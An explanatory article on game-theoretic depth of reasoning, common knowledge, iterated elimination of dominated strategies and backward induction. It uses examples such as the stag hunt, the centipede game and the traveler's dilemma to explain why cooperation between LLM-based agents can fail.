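# How deeply agents reason about one another, and why cooperation between AI systems can break down

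## What it means to reason about another player

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each agent in such a situation has a reason to predict the others. It can predict only what they will do, or it can also consider what they expect it to do, what they think it expects of them, and so on indefinitely. Economists and philosophers worked out most of the theory with people in mind, but it applies equally to software agents, including those that run on large language models and use tools and memory to carry out tasks with little supervision.

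Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an invented case. A retailer runs one agent that orders stock and another that sets prices. Both receive a forecast that demand for retro gaming consoles will rise by 300%. The stock agent places massive orders, on the assumption that prices will stay where they are. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%. The new prices kill the demand just as the shipments arrive, and the retailer has warehouses full of consoles that nobody will buy. The right order depended on the coming price, and the right price depended on the coming stock, but neither agent took the other's decision into account. (To say that a program "expects" something is shorthand: its output depends on some estimate of what the other program will do.)

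### Two games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. If all players move once, at the same time, a strategy is an action. In a longer game, it is a full plan, with a move for every point at which the player might have to act. Payoffs are numbers that rank outcomes by how much the player wants them, so they can reflect money, effort or another person's welfare.

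A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it believes the others will do. If the player is unsure, it weights each payoff by how likely it thinks the others' choices are and compares the totals for each strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and a game can have several equilibria.

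In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a player puts probability *p* on the other's cooperating. Cooperation then pays 3*p* on average. Defection pays 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + 4*p*. Defection is ahead by 1 + *p*, whatever *p* is, so the player can choose without predicting anything. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. (Some authors pay the lone defector 4 instead of 5, which changes nothing in the argument.)

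The argument assumes that one player's choice carries no information about the other's. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this assumption can fail for software, because people routinely copy programs. An agent that faces its own copy has reason to expect the copy to make the same choice. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes an agent should expect given that it has chosen them, so in this case it favours cooperation. Causal decision theory still favours defection, because neither copy's choice causes the other's, and philosophers have not settled the dispute.

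The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a deer only if each keeps to his post, and a hare runs past one of them. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives the two-player version these payoffs:

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here a player's best choice depends on what they predict the other will do. Hunting stag yields 4*p* on average, where *p* is now the probability that the other hunts stag, and hunting hare gives 3 for certain. Stag is therefore the best response only if *p* is above three quarters. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts *p* at one half, expects 2 from stag and hunts hare. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises and hunts stag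 with probability three quarters. As Skyrms says, rational players can reach the better outcome, in which both hunt stag, but they need "a measure of trust" to do so.

### Two senses of cooperation

People call the good outcome in both tables "cooperation", but the obstacles to it differ. The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, meaning that each player gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Players therefore have to resist the temptation to defect. The stag hunt is a coordination game, in which players gain if their choices fit together and lose if they don't. Each player has to trust the other to join a risky joint action, and a player who is sure the other will join has no temptation to defect.

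Reassurance therefore solves the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. A stag hunter who is convinced that the partner will turn up does best by turning up too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain from defecting rises from 1 to 2 when a player is convinced that the partner will cooperate.

*Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) shows that a small change in circumstances can decide whether a player needs to think about the other at all. Two men sit side by side in a rowing boat with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat goes in circles, so each wants to row only if the other does, which makes this a stag hunt. If they instead sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, and a hot dinner is waiting on the far shore, each man wants to row whether or not the other does, so they cooperate without having to reason about each other.

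Trust is harder in larger groups. Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow, but that a thousand could not. With the stag hunt payoffs, stag is a player's best response to a single partner if the player thinks that partner is at least 75% likely to join. If there are ten other hunters who decide independently, and the hunt fails unless everybody joins, the player needs to think each of them is about 97% likely to join.

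A social dilemma can also become a coordination game when it is repeated. Suppose that after every round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 60% chance of another, and that the players have just two strategies. They can always defect, or they can play what Skyrms calls Trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and to defect from then on. With the payoffs in the table above, two Trigger players can expect to earn 7.5 each over the whole game, and two constant defectors 2.5 each. When a constant defector meets a Trigger player, the defector can expect 6.5 and the Trigger player 1.5. Trigger is therefore the best response to Trigger, and constant defection is the best response to constant defection. A player should choose Trigger if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The best choice now depends on what a player expects the other to do, which it doesn't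 in a single round.

### Private, shared and common knowledge

To predict whether her partner will hunt stag, a hunter has to consider what he expects her to do. He faces the same payoffs, so he will hunt stag only if he is more than 75% sure that she will. His confidence depends in turn on what he thinks she expects him to do. How far they can carry this reasoning depends on what each knows about the other's knowledge.

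The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Suppose the class has only two students, Ana and Ben. If only Ana has heard the news, her knowledge is private. If the instructor writes to each of them separately, both know, but each may think the other doesn't. This is shared knowledge to depth 1. If each then sees the message on the other's phone without the other noticing, Ana knows that Ben knows and Ben knows that Ana knows, so their knowledge reaches depth 2. It goes no deeper because neither knows that the other has seen their message. If one of them then tells the other aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact immediately becomes common knowledge, meaning that both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

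Formally, K¹(*A*) means that every agent knows *A*, K²(*A*) means that every agent knows K¹(*A*), and in general Kᵐ(*A*) means that every agent knows Kᵐ⁻¹(*A*). Shared knowledge to depth *n* means that K¹ to Kⁿ hold and Kⁿ⁺¹ does not. Common knowledge means that Kᵐ holds for every *m*. Philosophers often call what the agents share at a finite depth "mutual knowledge".

### Depth of reasoning

Common knowledge describes what is available to the agents, but an agent may not use all of it. Its depth of reasoning is the number of layers of "what they think I think" that it works through before it acts. The retailer's pricing agent worked through none. It would have reasoned one layer deep if it had considered what the stock agent was about to order, and two layers deep if it had considered what price the stock agent expected it to set.

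A puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 makes the layers of reasoning easy to count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, some of the guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each guest sees every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy guest has wiped her face.

- With one messy guest, she sees only clean faces, knows that the cook means her, and wipes her face at the first ring.
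- With two, Ana and Ben, nothing happens at the first ring. Ana then reasons that if her own face were clean, Ben would have seen no sauce anywhere and would have wiped his. He did not, so she must be messy. Ben reasons likewise, and both wipe at the second ring.
- With three, each messy guest has to work out what the second would have concluded about the third, and all three wipe at the third ring.

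In general, if *k* guests are messy, they all wipe their faces at the *k*th ring, after *k* − 1 layers of reasoning about one another. When *k* is 2 or more, every guest could already see that somebody was messy. The announcement still matters because it makes this common knowledge, which the guests need to start the chain of inference.

The puzzle also shows what happens when a guest misjudges how far another reasons. Suppose that Ben alone is messy and, through inattention, fails to draw even the first conclusion. Ana, whose face is clean, sees him sit still through the first ring. She wrongly assumes that he made the inference, validly concludes from this that her own face is messy, and wipes it at the second ring.

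### The idealised player and real agents

Game theorists usually assume that a player knows the game and its payoffs, believes everything that follows logically from its own beliefs, and always chooses a best response. They also assume that all of this is common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. In many games, theorists can rule out a good part of the available strategies from these assumptions alone, by removing dominated strategies round by round.

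Common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, although people often suppose it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "neither necessary nor sufficient" for equilibrium play. In the stag hunt, suppose Ana hunts stag because she expects Ben to do so, and she expects this because she thinks he expects the same of her. Ben hunts hare because he expects Ana to hunt hare, believing that she expects the same of him. Each chooses a best response to what they expect, each regards the other as perfectly rational, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs contain no contradiction at any layer. Yet Ana goes home with nothing and Ben with a hare, because Ana was wrong about what Ben would do and he was wrong about her. If two players correctly predict each other's choices and each chooses a best response, they are in equilibrium even if neither has any view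 on whether the other is rational. A stag hunter therefore cannot work out which equilibrium to aim for through unlimited depth of reasoning alone.

Real agents fall short of the ideal first because their computation is finite, so they cannot work through infinitely many layers. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, answered part of this difficulty by distinguishing what people actually believe from what they have reason to believe. Ana and Ben need not think through a hundred layers about the late instructor, because the open remark gives them reason to believe any layer they might check. This makes common knowledge less mysterious, but it does not mean that Ana and Ben act on every layer. *Who's afraid of common knowledge? (2024)*, an article in *Philosophical Studies*, goes further and reserves common knowledge for ideally rational people,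 who on its account differ in kind from ordinary people. On this view, theories about ideally rational people can stand, but they do not predict how ordinary people will behave. That seems too strong for simple games, where reasoning through one or two layers often leads to the same choice as reasoning through infinitely many. The warning has more force in games where the choice depends on later layers.

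Habit is another source of error. Many agents, human and artificial, repeat what has worked in the past and reason little about their current partner. Skyrms examines a standard model of cultural evolution in which strategies spread when they do better than average. With the stag hunt payoffs, stag hunting spreads only if more than three quarters of the population already hunt stag. Below that share, everyone learns to hunt hare, and an agent that learned in such a population will pass up the stag even with a partner who would have joined it.

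Agents also model one another incorrectly. Reid and colleagues list "deficient theory of mind" among six ways that systems of several language-model agents fail. They use the term for an agent that makes false assumptions, or none, about what the others know, want or will do. They add that a language-model agent's view of its peers may change between interactions, because the model reprocesses its record of past exchanges each time. Some theorists have responded to these limits with level-k players, who reason through a fixed number of steps.

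### Why it matters for AI agents

Companies that began with single agents are moving to several. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a personnel agent handling a new hire has to coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up the payroll. Testing each agent alone will miss failures that arise only between them, even when one organisation controls them all. Agents with different owners may not even share a goal. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major part.

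They also construct a case in which two agents want almost the same thing as the people they serve. The agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker half, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its half. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both chose 7, each would get 9. But when both choose the same quality above 0, either can gain by going one step lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of 2.

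## Eliminating strategies round by round

Conitzer and Oesterheld's two service agents can reason down to quality 0 without guessing what the other will choose. Each agent first rules out any choice that could never be its best response, then any choice that can no longer be a best response once the first ones are gone, and so on. Game theorists call this repeated elimination and use it as their standard account of what players with unlimited depth of reasoning can conclude.

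### Strict and weak dominance

Let *u*(*s*, *o*) be a player's payoff from strategy *s* when the other players choose the combination of strategies *o*. Strategy *t* strictly dominates *s* if *u*(*t*, *o*) > *u*(*s*, *o*) for every *o*. It weakly dominates *s* if *u*(*t*, *o*) ≥ *u*(*s*, *o*) for every *o*, with strict inequality for at least one. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation because it yields 5 rather than 3 when the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 when the other player defects.

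The British television show *Golden Balls*, which Bonanno (2015) uses in a game theory textbook, can serve as an example of weak dominance. Sarah and Steven each secretly choose to split or steal $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Suppose Sarah cares only about her own winnings. Stealing gains her an extra $50,000 if Steven splits and makes no difference if he steals, so it weakly dominates splitting. If the show paid each player even one dollar when both steal, stealing would strictly dominate splitting.

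A random mixture of strategies can dominate a strategy that no single alternative dominates. In another of Bonanno's examples, one player has three strategies with these payoffs:

| Player's own payoff | Other plays D | Other plays E |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 2 | 0 |

A player who chooses A with probability one third and C with probability two thirds gets 4/3 on average in either column. This mixture strictly dominates B, even though neither A nor C alone beats B in both columns.

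Mixtures matter because of a result that the economist David Pearce published in 1984. In a two-player game, a strategy or mixture strictly dominates *s* exactly when *s* is not a best response to any belief about the other player. A rational player chooses a best response to its beliefs, so it never plays a strictly dominated strategy. Any strategy that nothing strictly dominates is a best response to some belief, and a rational player with that belief could choose it.

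### The procedure and the beliefs behind it

Repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies works as follows:

1. Start with the full game.
2. For each player, find every strategy that another strategy or a mixture strictly dominates, counting only those strategies of the others that still remain.
3. Remove all of these strategies, and go back to step 2 with the smaller game.
4. Stop when a round removes nothing.

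In a finite game the procedure ends after finitely many rounds, and each player always has at least one strategy left. Bonanno gives this example, in which the row player's payoff again comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 6 | 3, 2 | 8, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 9 | 0, 0 | 4, 12 |
| **Bottom** | 8, 3 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

Round one removes only Middle, because Top gives the row player a higher payoff in every column. Right survives round one because it is the column player's best response to Middle. With Middle gone, Right gives the column player 0 in both remaining rows, while Left gives at least 3, so round two removes Right, after which no more strategies can be eliminated.

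In the first round, the row player only has to be rational to avoid Middle. In the second, the column player also has to believe that the row player is rational to give up Right, because otherwise the row player might still play Middle. A third round that removed one of the row player's strategies would require the row player to believe that the column player believes that the row player is rational.

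Halpern and Pass (2018) write this pattern as a recursive formula in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*. A player satisfies condition 1 if it is rational. It satisfies condition *k* + 1 if it is rational and believes that every other player satisfies condition *k*. The strategies that survive *k* rounds are those that a player can choose while satisfying condition *k*. So *k* rounds require *k* − 1 layers of belief about the other players, the same number that *k* messy guests needed in the barbecue example.

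The players must also know one another's payoffs, and know that the others know them. *Distributed iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies* (Witzel, Apt and Zvesper, 2018) describes a three-player game in which elimination stalls because the players lack this knowledge. In effect, Ana, Ben and Carol each choose left or right. Ana does better with right whatever the others do, Ben wants to match Ana, and Carol wants to match Ben. If all this is common knowledge, Ana rules out left in round one, Ben in round two and Carol in round three.

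Now suppose each starts out knowing only their own preferences, and they can share them only privately, in pairs. After every pair has talked, Carol knows what Ana and Ben want. But she doesn't know that Ben has heard from Ana, so she can't conclude that he will choose right. A single conversation among all three would have let her conclude this.

### A guessing game

Two players each guess a number from 0 to 100, and each earns more the closer its guess is to two thirds of the other's. If Ben guesses *y*, Ana's best response is 2*y*/3. Ben cannot guess more than 100, so Ana's target is never above 66⅔. Any guess above 66⅔ is therefore further from her target than 66⅔ is, whatever Ben guesses, so 66⅔ strictly dominates every higher guess. Round one removes only these higher guesses, because any guess *x* from 0 to 66⅔ is the best response to a guess Ben could make, 3*x*/2.

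In round two, Ana assumes that Ben is rational. His guess is then at most 66⅔, so her target is at most 44.4 and she can rule out any higher guess. Each further round multiplies the highest remaining guess by two thirds, so after *n* rounds only guesses up to 100 × (2/3)ⁿ remain.

| Rounds | Highest surviving guess | What Ana has to believe, if she is rational |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | Nothing about Ben |
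| 2 | 44.4 | Ben is rational |
| 3 | 29.6 | Ben is rational and believes that Ana is |
| 4 | 19.8 | Ben is rational, and believes that Ana is rational and believes that he is |
| 11 | 1.16 | Ten layers of this kind |
| 12 | 0.77 | Eleven layers |

The highest surviving guess falls below 1 after 12 rounds and below 0.01 after 23. No finite number of rounds eliminates every guess above 0, but only 0 survives every round. If the players' rationality is common knowledge, both therefore guess 0 and hit their targets exactly.

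If the players may guess only whole numbers, elimination leaves two possible guesses, 0 and 1. The highest surviving guess falls to 67 in round one, then to 45, 30, 20, 13, 9, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, where the procedure stops in round eleven. If a player expects the other to guess 1, the target is two thirds, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so 1 is a best response to 1. Likewise, 0 is the best response to 0. The players therefore face a coordination game, in which both would be better off at 0.

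Ana does not need to know how quickly Ben's earnings fall with distance, only that he prefers to be closer. Elimination by mixtures requires more knowledge. In Bonanno's example with A, B and C, the other player can rule out B only if they know how the first player weighs a gamble between A and C against a guaranteed payoff of 1. Bonanno writes that expecting one player to know this about another is often, and perhaps almost always, "very unrealistic".

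### What common knowledge of rationality allows

In 1984 Pearce and another economist, Douglas Bernheim, independently defined the strategies that a player can justify by beliefs which are themselves justifiable, and so on without end. They called such strategies rationalizable. A strategy is rationalizable if there is a set of strategies for each player such that:

- the strategy belongs to its own player's set, and
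- every strategy in each set is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to strategies in the other players' sets.

In Bonanno's three-by-three game, the sets {Top, Bottom} and {Left, Centre} meet this definition. Top is the best response to Centre, Centre to Bottom, Bottom to Left, and Left to Top, so each strategy is a best response to another strategy in the sets. Middle fails because no belief justifies it, and Right fails because only a belief that gives weight to Middle could justify it. Elimination removed the same two strategies. Pearce showed that the two methods always agree in two-player games.

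Halpern and Pass credit Tan and Werlang (1988) with a theorem that links both methods to common knowledge. In a finite game, a strategy survives repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies if and only if a player can choose it while it is common knowledge that everyone is rational.

Bonanno proves the theorem in two steps. Suppose first that rationality is common knowledge. Then everyone is rational in every situation that some player thinks possible, or thinks that another player thinks possible, and so on. So no one in these situations plays a strategy that round one removes. Players in these situations therefore give no weight to such strategies, and none of them chooses a strategy that round two removes, because it would not be a best response. The same argument applies to each later round.

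For the other direction, imagine one situation for every combination of surviving strategies. In each situation, every player knows its own strategy and holds a belief about the others' surviving strategies that makes that strategy a best response. Such a belief must exist, because otherwise something would strictly dominate the strategy and the procedure would have removed it. Everyone is rational in every situation that anyone considers possible, so everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

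This second half of the proof holds even if the players are wrong about one another's choices, as the mismatched stag hunters were. In each of the four combinations that survive in the three-by-three game, one player would have done better by choosing differently, so none of them is a Nash equilibrium.

With three or more players, the match between elimination and best responses holds only if a player is allowed to believe that the others' choices are linked. Ana might believe that Ben and Carol will turn the same way, with left and right equally likely, even though they choose separately. Bonanno constructs a strategy that is a best response to such a belief but not to any belief that treats the two choices as independent.

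*The Role of Monotonicity in the Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games* (Apt and Zvesper, 2010) shows that the first half of the theorem holds if the players are rational and have common belief that they are, which is slightly weaker than common knowledge. The paper also extends this half to games with infinitely many strategies, such as the guessing game.

### When the order of elimination matters

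Some theorists remove one strategy at a time instead of removing every dominated strategy in each round. With strict dominance in a finite game, the same strategies survive either way. Suppose that *t* strictly dominates *s*, and that a theorist leaves *s* in the game while removing others. Removing another player's strategy leaves fewer cases in which *t* has to beat *s*, so *t* still dominates *s*. If the theorist removes *t*, it is because another strategy dominates *t*, and that strategy also dominates *s*. So *s* stays dominated until the theorist removes it.

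In infinite games this argument can break down. Crescenzi (2026), in *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, discusses a single player who names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. For every number there is a higher one that dominates it, so removing all the dominated numbers at once leaves none. But if the numbers above ½ are removed first, and then those below it, ½ remains because all the numbers that dominated it have already been removed.

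Crescenzi proves that the problem cannot arise if the strategy sets are compact and payoffs are upper semicontinuous. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Payoffs are upper semicontinuous if they never drop suddenly at the limit of a sequence of strategies. The guessing game meets both conditions if earnings fall smoothly with distance.

Weak dominance can depend on order even in a small finite game. Bonanno's example has four rows and two columns:

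| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **W** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Y** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Z** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

X strictly dominates both Y and Z. Suppose we remove Y first. The column player now gets the same payoff from Left and Right except in row Z, where Right is better, so Right weakly dominates Left. Once we remove Left, X is the row player's best choice, and each player gets 2. If we remove Z first instead, the column player's payoffs differ only in row Y, where Left is better, so Left weakly dominates Right. Once we remove Right, the row player chooses W, and the payoffs are 4 and 0.

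Weak dominance requires at least one case in which the dominated strategy does worse, and an earlier removal can eliminate that case. Bonanno therefore defines the procedure so that each round removes every weakly dominated strategy at once. Here, this removes Y and Z together. The column player then has no reason to prefer either column, and the procedure stops, leaving all four combinations of W or X with Left or Right.

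That rule gives a unique result, but it does not solve a deeper problem with the players' beliefs. As Halpern and Pass explain, a player has a reason to avoid every weakly dominated strategy only if it thinks the others might play any strategy. In round two, however, it must assume that nobody will play the strategies removed in round one. No belief can meet every round's requirements at once unless round one removed nothing.

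In 2008, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler proposed a way around this in which players treat removed strategies as infinitely unlikely but not impossible. Halpern and Pass instead use ordinary probabilities, and have each player assign some probability to every strategy that fits its current assumption about how rational the others are.

The theorem about common knowledge of rationality therefore does not carry over to weak dominance, as Apt and Zvesper confirm with games of two strategies each. In *Golden Balls*, for example, suppose that Sarah and Steven care only about money and each is certain the other will steal. Neither then loses anything by splitting, so both may cooperate and go home with $50,000. Their rationality may even be common knowledge, although each was wrong about what the other would do. But if Sarah thinks there is even a small chance that Steven will split, she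 does better to steal.

### What elimination implies for cooperation

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the first round eliminates cooperation, so rational players will defect however deeply they reason about each other. A promise to cooperate does not help unless something enforces it. Bonanno points out that a player gains by breaking the promise whether they expect the other player to keep it or break it.

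The result can change if the players' preferences change. If Sarah prefers an equal split to taking everything, and would rather Steven win the money than nobody, then splitting strictly dominates stealing. She can then choose to split without predicting what Steven will do, just as a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma can defect without predicting the other player's choice.

In the stag hunt, by contrast, elimination never begins. Each choice is the best response when the other hunter makes the same choice, so neither dominates the other. All four combinations survive, including the two in which one hunter waits for the deer alone. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore not enough to make the hunters cooperate. Each also needs a reason to expect the other to hunt stag, such as a habit of hunting it together.

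Depth affects what elimination can rule out only in games between these two extremes, where elimination takes more than one round. The extra rounds help in the guessing game by leading both players to the guess at which neither misses its target. But they do harm in the game between the service agents, because the agent that chooses the lower quality earns a bonus, which the two share if they tie.

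Quality 7 is never a best response in that game. If an agent thinks the other might choose 6 or 7, it does better with 6. If it is sure the other will choose 5 or less, it does better with the highest quality it thinks the other might choose, which gives it a chance of sharing the bonus. By Pearce's result, some mixture must therefore strictly dominate 7, such as one that puts most of its weight on 6 and a little on each lower quality. Every quality from 0 to 6 survives round one because it is the best response to the quality one step above.

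Once 7 is gone, round two removes 6 for the same reason. Each round removes one quality, until only 0 remains after round seven. After *n* rounds, the best remaining outcome with equal quality is for both agents to choose 7 − *n*, which gives each a payoff of 9 − *n*. Two agents that are rational but assume nothing about each other could still both choose 6 and earn 8 each. If they can also reason six layers deep about each other, and believe in each other's rationality at every layer, they choose 0 and earn 2 each. Layers of reasoning can undo cooperation in much the same way in a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will be repeated a fixed number of times.

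## How a known end undoes cooperation

Suppose Ana and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma ten times, with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects). Each sees what the other did in every earlier round and wants the highest total, and both know that the tenth round is the last. They earn 30 each if they always cooperate and 10 each if they always defect. Unlike in a single round, Ben can answer a defection with defections of his own. This threat gives Ana a reason to cooperate only if his later choices depend on what she does now. Backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, implies that they don't.

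### The argument from the last round

In round ten, the players' choices can't affect any later rounds. Whatever happened in the first nine, a rational player defects, just as in a single-round game.

In round nine, Ana has a reason to cooperate only if Ben might reward her for it in round ten. If she believes he is rational, she expects him to defect in round ten whatever she does, so she defects in round nine.

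In round eight, she has to consider whether Ben might reward her in round nine or round ten. She can rule out round ten as before. To rule out round nine, she has to believe that Ben will reason about that round as she did, which means believing that he believes she is rational. Each earlier round adds another layer:

| Round | What a rational Ana has to believe in order to defect | Layers |
|---|---|---|
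| 10 | Nothing about Ben | 0 |
| 9 | Ben is rational | 1 |
| 8 | Ben is rational and believes that Ana is | 2 |
| 7 | Ben is rational, and believes that Ana is rational and believes that he is | 3 |
| 1 | Nine layers of this kind | 9 |

In a game of *N* rounds, the argument for defecting in round *r* requires *N* − *r* layers of belief. In a ten-round game, a player who stops after two layers can therefore apply it only to rounds eight, nine and ten. Players who apply it all the way back to round one earn a third of what they could have. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, call this outcome "clearly and dramatically inefficient".

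Strict dominance alone does not take the players this far. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's previous move. A version changed to always defect in round ten only weakly dominates it. The changed version earns more whenever the original would cooperate in round ten, but the two earn the same 9 against a partner who defects in every round, because both defect from round two onwards.

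No other strategy strictly dominates tit-for-tat either, because tit-for-tat is a best response to at least one unusual partner. This partner cooperates for the first eight rounds as long as Ana does, defects in round nine, and cooperates in round ten only if Ana has cooperated in all nine earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat earns 29 against this partner, and no other strategy earns more.

To reach defection in round one, the players need to do more than avoid strictly dominated strategies. They have to choose well even in situations they do not expect to arise, and keep believing that the other players are rational even after a move that a rational player would not have made.

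### The centipede game and the traveler's dilemma

In the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, the players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses payoffs that give the following for six moves:

| Move | Who moves | Ana's payoff if the game stops here | Ben's payoff if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
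| 1 | Ana | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Ana | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Ben | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | Ana | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | Ben | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | | 8 | 7 |

At move 6, Ben gets 8 if he stops and 7 if he doesn't, so he stops. Ana expects this, so at move 5 she stops and gets 6 instead of continuing and getting 5. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so Ana stops at move 1. She gets 2 and Ben gets 1, although each would have got at least 7 if neither had stopped.

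Ana needs five layers of belief to reach this conclusion. In a game of fixed length, the argument uses only finitely many layers, although *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988) reports that game theorists have generally assumed players need common knowledge of rationality to solve games of this kind.

In the traveler's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, two players choose only once, at the same time. An airline has lost identical items belonging to two travelers and asks each to claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveler that amount. If they differ, it pays both travelers the lower claim, plus $2 for the one who made it and minus $2 for the other.

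The best response to a claim of 100 is 99, which earns 101. The best response to 99 is 98, and so on down to 2. A claim of 100 is never a best response, so repeated elimination removes it in round one. Round two removes 99, and after 98 rounds only 2 is left. A player needs 97 layers of belief to reach 2 this way.

A traveller who overestimates how far the partner reasons can lose much more than one who underestimates it. Claiming 2 against a partner who claims 100 earns 4, which is 97 less than a claim of 99 would have earned. Underestimating the partner loses only 2, since a claim of 99 against a claim of 2 earns 0 instead of 2. If the partner is sure to claim either 2 or 100, then 99 earns more on average than 2 when the chance of 100 is above 2 in 99, or about 2%.

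### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, they reach the outcome backward induction predicts. The theorem applies to finite games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. It therefore covers the centipede game but not the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the players choose simultaneously in each round.

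*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the proof in full. It models what the players know as a set of possible states. Each state specifies a complete strategy for every player, including moves at points that play never reaches. Players know their own strategy but may not know which state is the actual one. A player is rational if, at every point where it is their turn, they do not know of another strategy that would give them a better outcome from there on. The proof also assumes that a player who has to move is never indifferent between two outcomes that are still possible.

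The proof then works from the end of the game:

1. At the last move, the player knows exactly what each option pays, so a rational player takes the best one.
2. Now take an earlier move, and suppose that common knowledge of rationality has already been shown to force the backward-induction choice at every later point.
3. If rationality is common knowledge, the player who has to move knows that it is. That player therefore knows that everyone will make the backward-induction choice from then on.
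4. If the player planned any other choice now, they would know of a strategy that pays more, which contradicts their rationality. So they make the backward-induction choice here too.
5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 extends the conclusion back to the first move.

The tutorial also proves that backward induction in these games amounts to removing weakly dominated strategies in a particular order, starting from the end of the game. The order matters, as it did in Bonanno's example with four rows, because in some games a different order removes the strategies that backward induction selects.

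### What to believe after a surprising move

By backward induction, Ana should stop at move 1 because of what Ben would do at move 2. But Ben gets to move only if Ana continues, which she would not do if their rationality were common knowledge. If she does continue, Ben has evidence against the assumption that was supposed to guide him. The economists Philip Reny and Ken Binmore and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker each raised a version of this objection. Binmore, who questioned backward induction in a 1987 paper, holds that after such a deviation rational players "would not necessarily use their backward-induction strategies".

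Ben's choice depends on why he thinks Ana continued. If he thinks it was a slip, he expects her to stop at move 3, which would leave him with 3, so he stops now and takes 4. If he concludes that she tends to continue, he can continue too and stop at move 4 for 6. Continuing is better for him if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that she will continue again. Ana can anticipate this. Stopping at move 1 gets her 2. Continuing gets her 1 if Ben stops and lets her secure 4 if he doesn't, so she too should continue if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will.

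Stalnaker built a model in which rationality is common knowledge and yet play does not reach the backward-induction outcome. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, shows that Stalnaker's result and Aumann's theorem are both correct, though they seem to conflict. Aumann and Stalnaker both require a player to be rational at points that play will not reach, but they interpret this requirement differently. Aumann judges Ben's choice at move 2 by what Ben knows in the actual state, where Ana stops at move 1. Stalnaker judges it by what Ben would know in the nearest state in which Ana continues, where he may think differently about her.

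Aumann calls the objection unsound, but he also shows that his result for the centipede game doesn't need the disputed assumption. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start only that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Let *m* be the last move that play could reach. If *m* is not the first move, the player at the previous move knows that the game will end at *m* and would do better to stop the game there instead. For example, if play could reach Ana's move 5 but go no further, Ben would get 5 when he could have taken 6 at move 4. So *m* must be the first move, and the proof doesn't depend on what anyone would do after a move that nobody makes.

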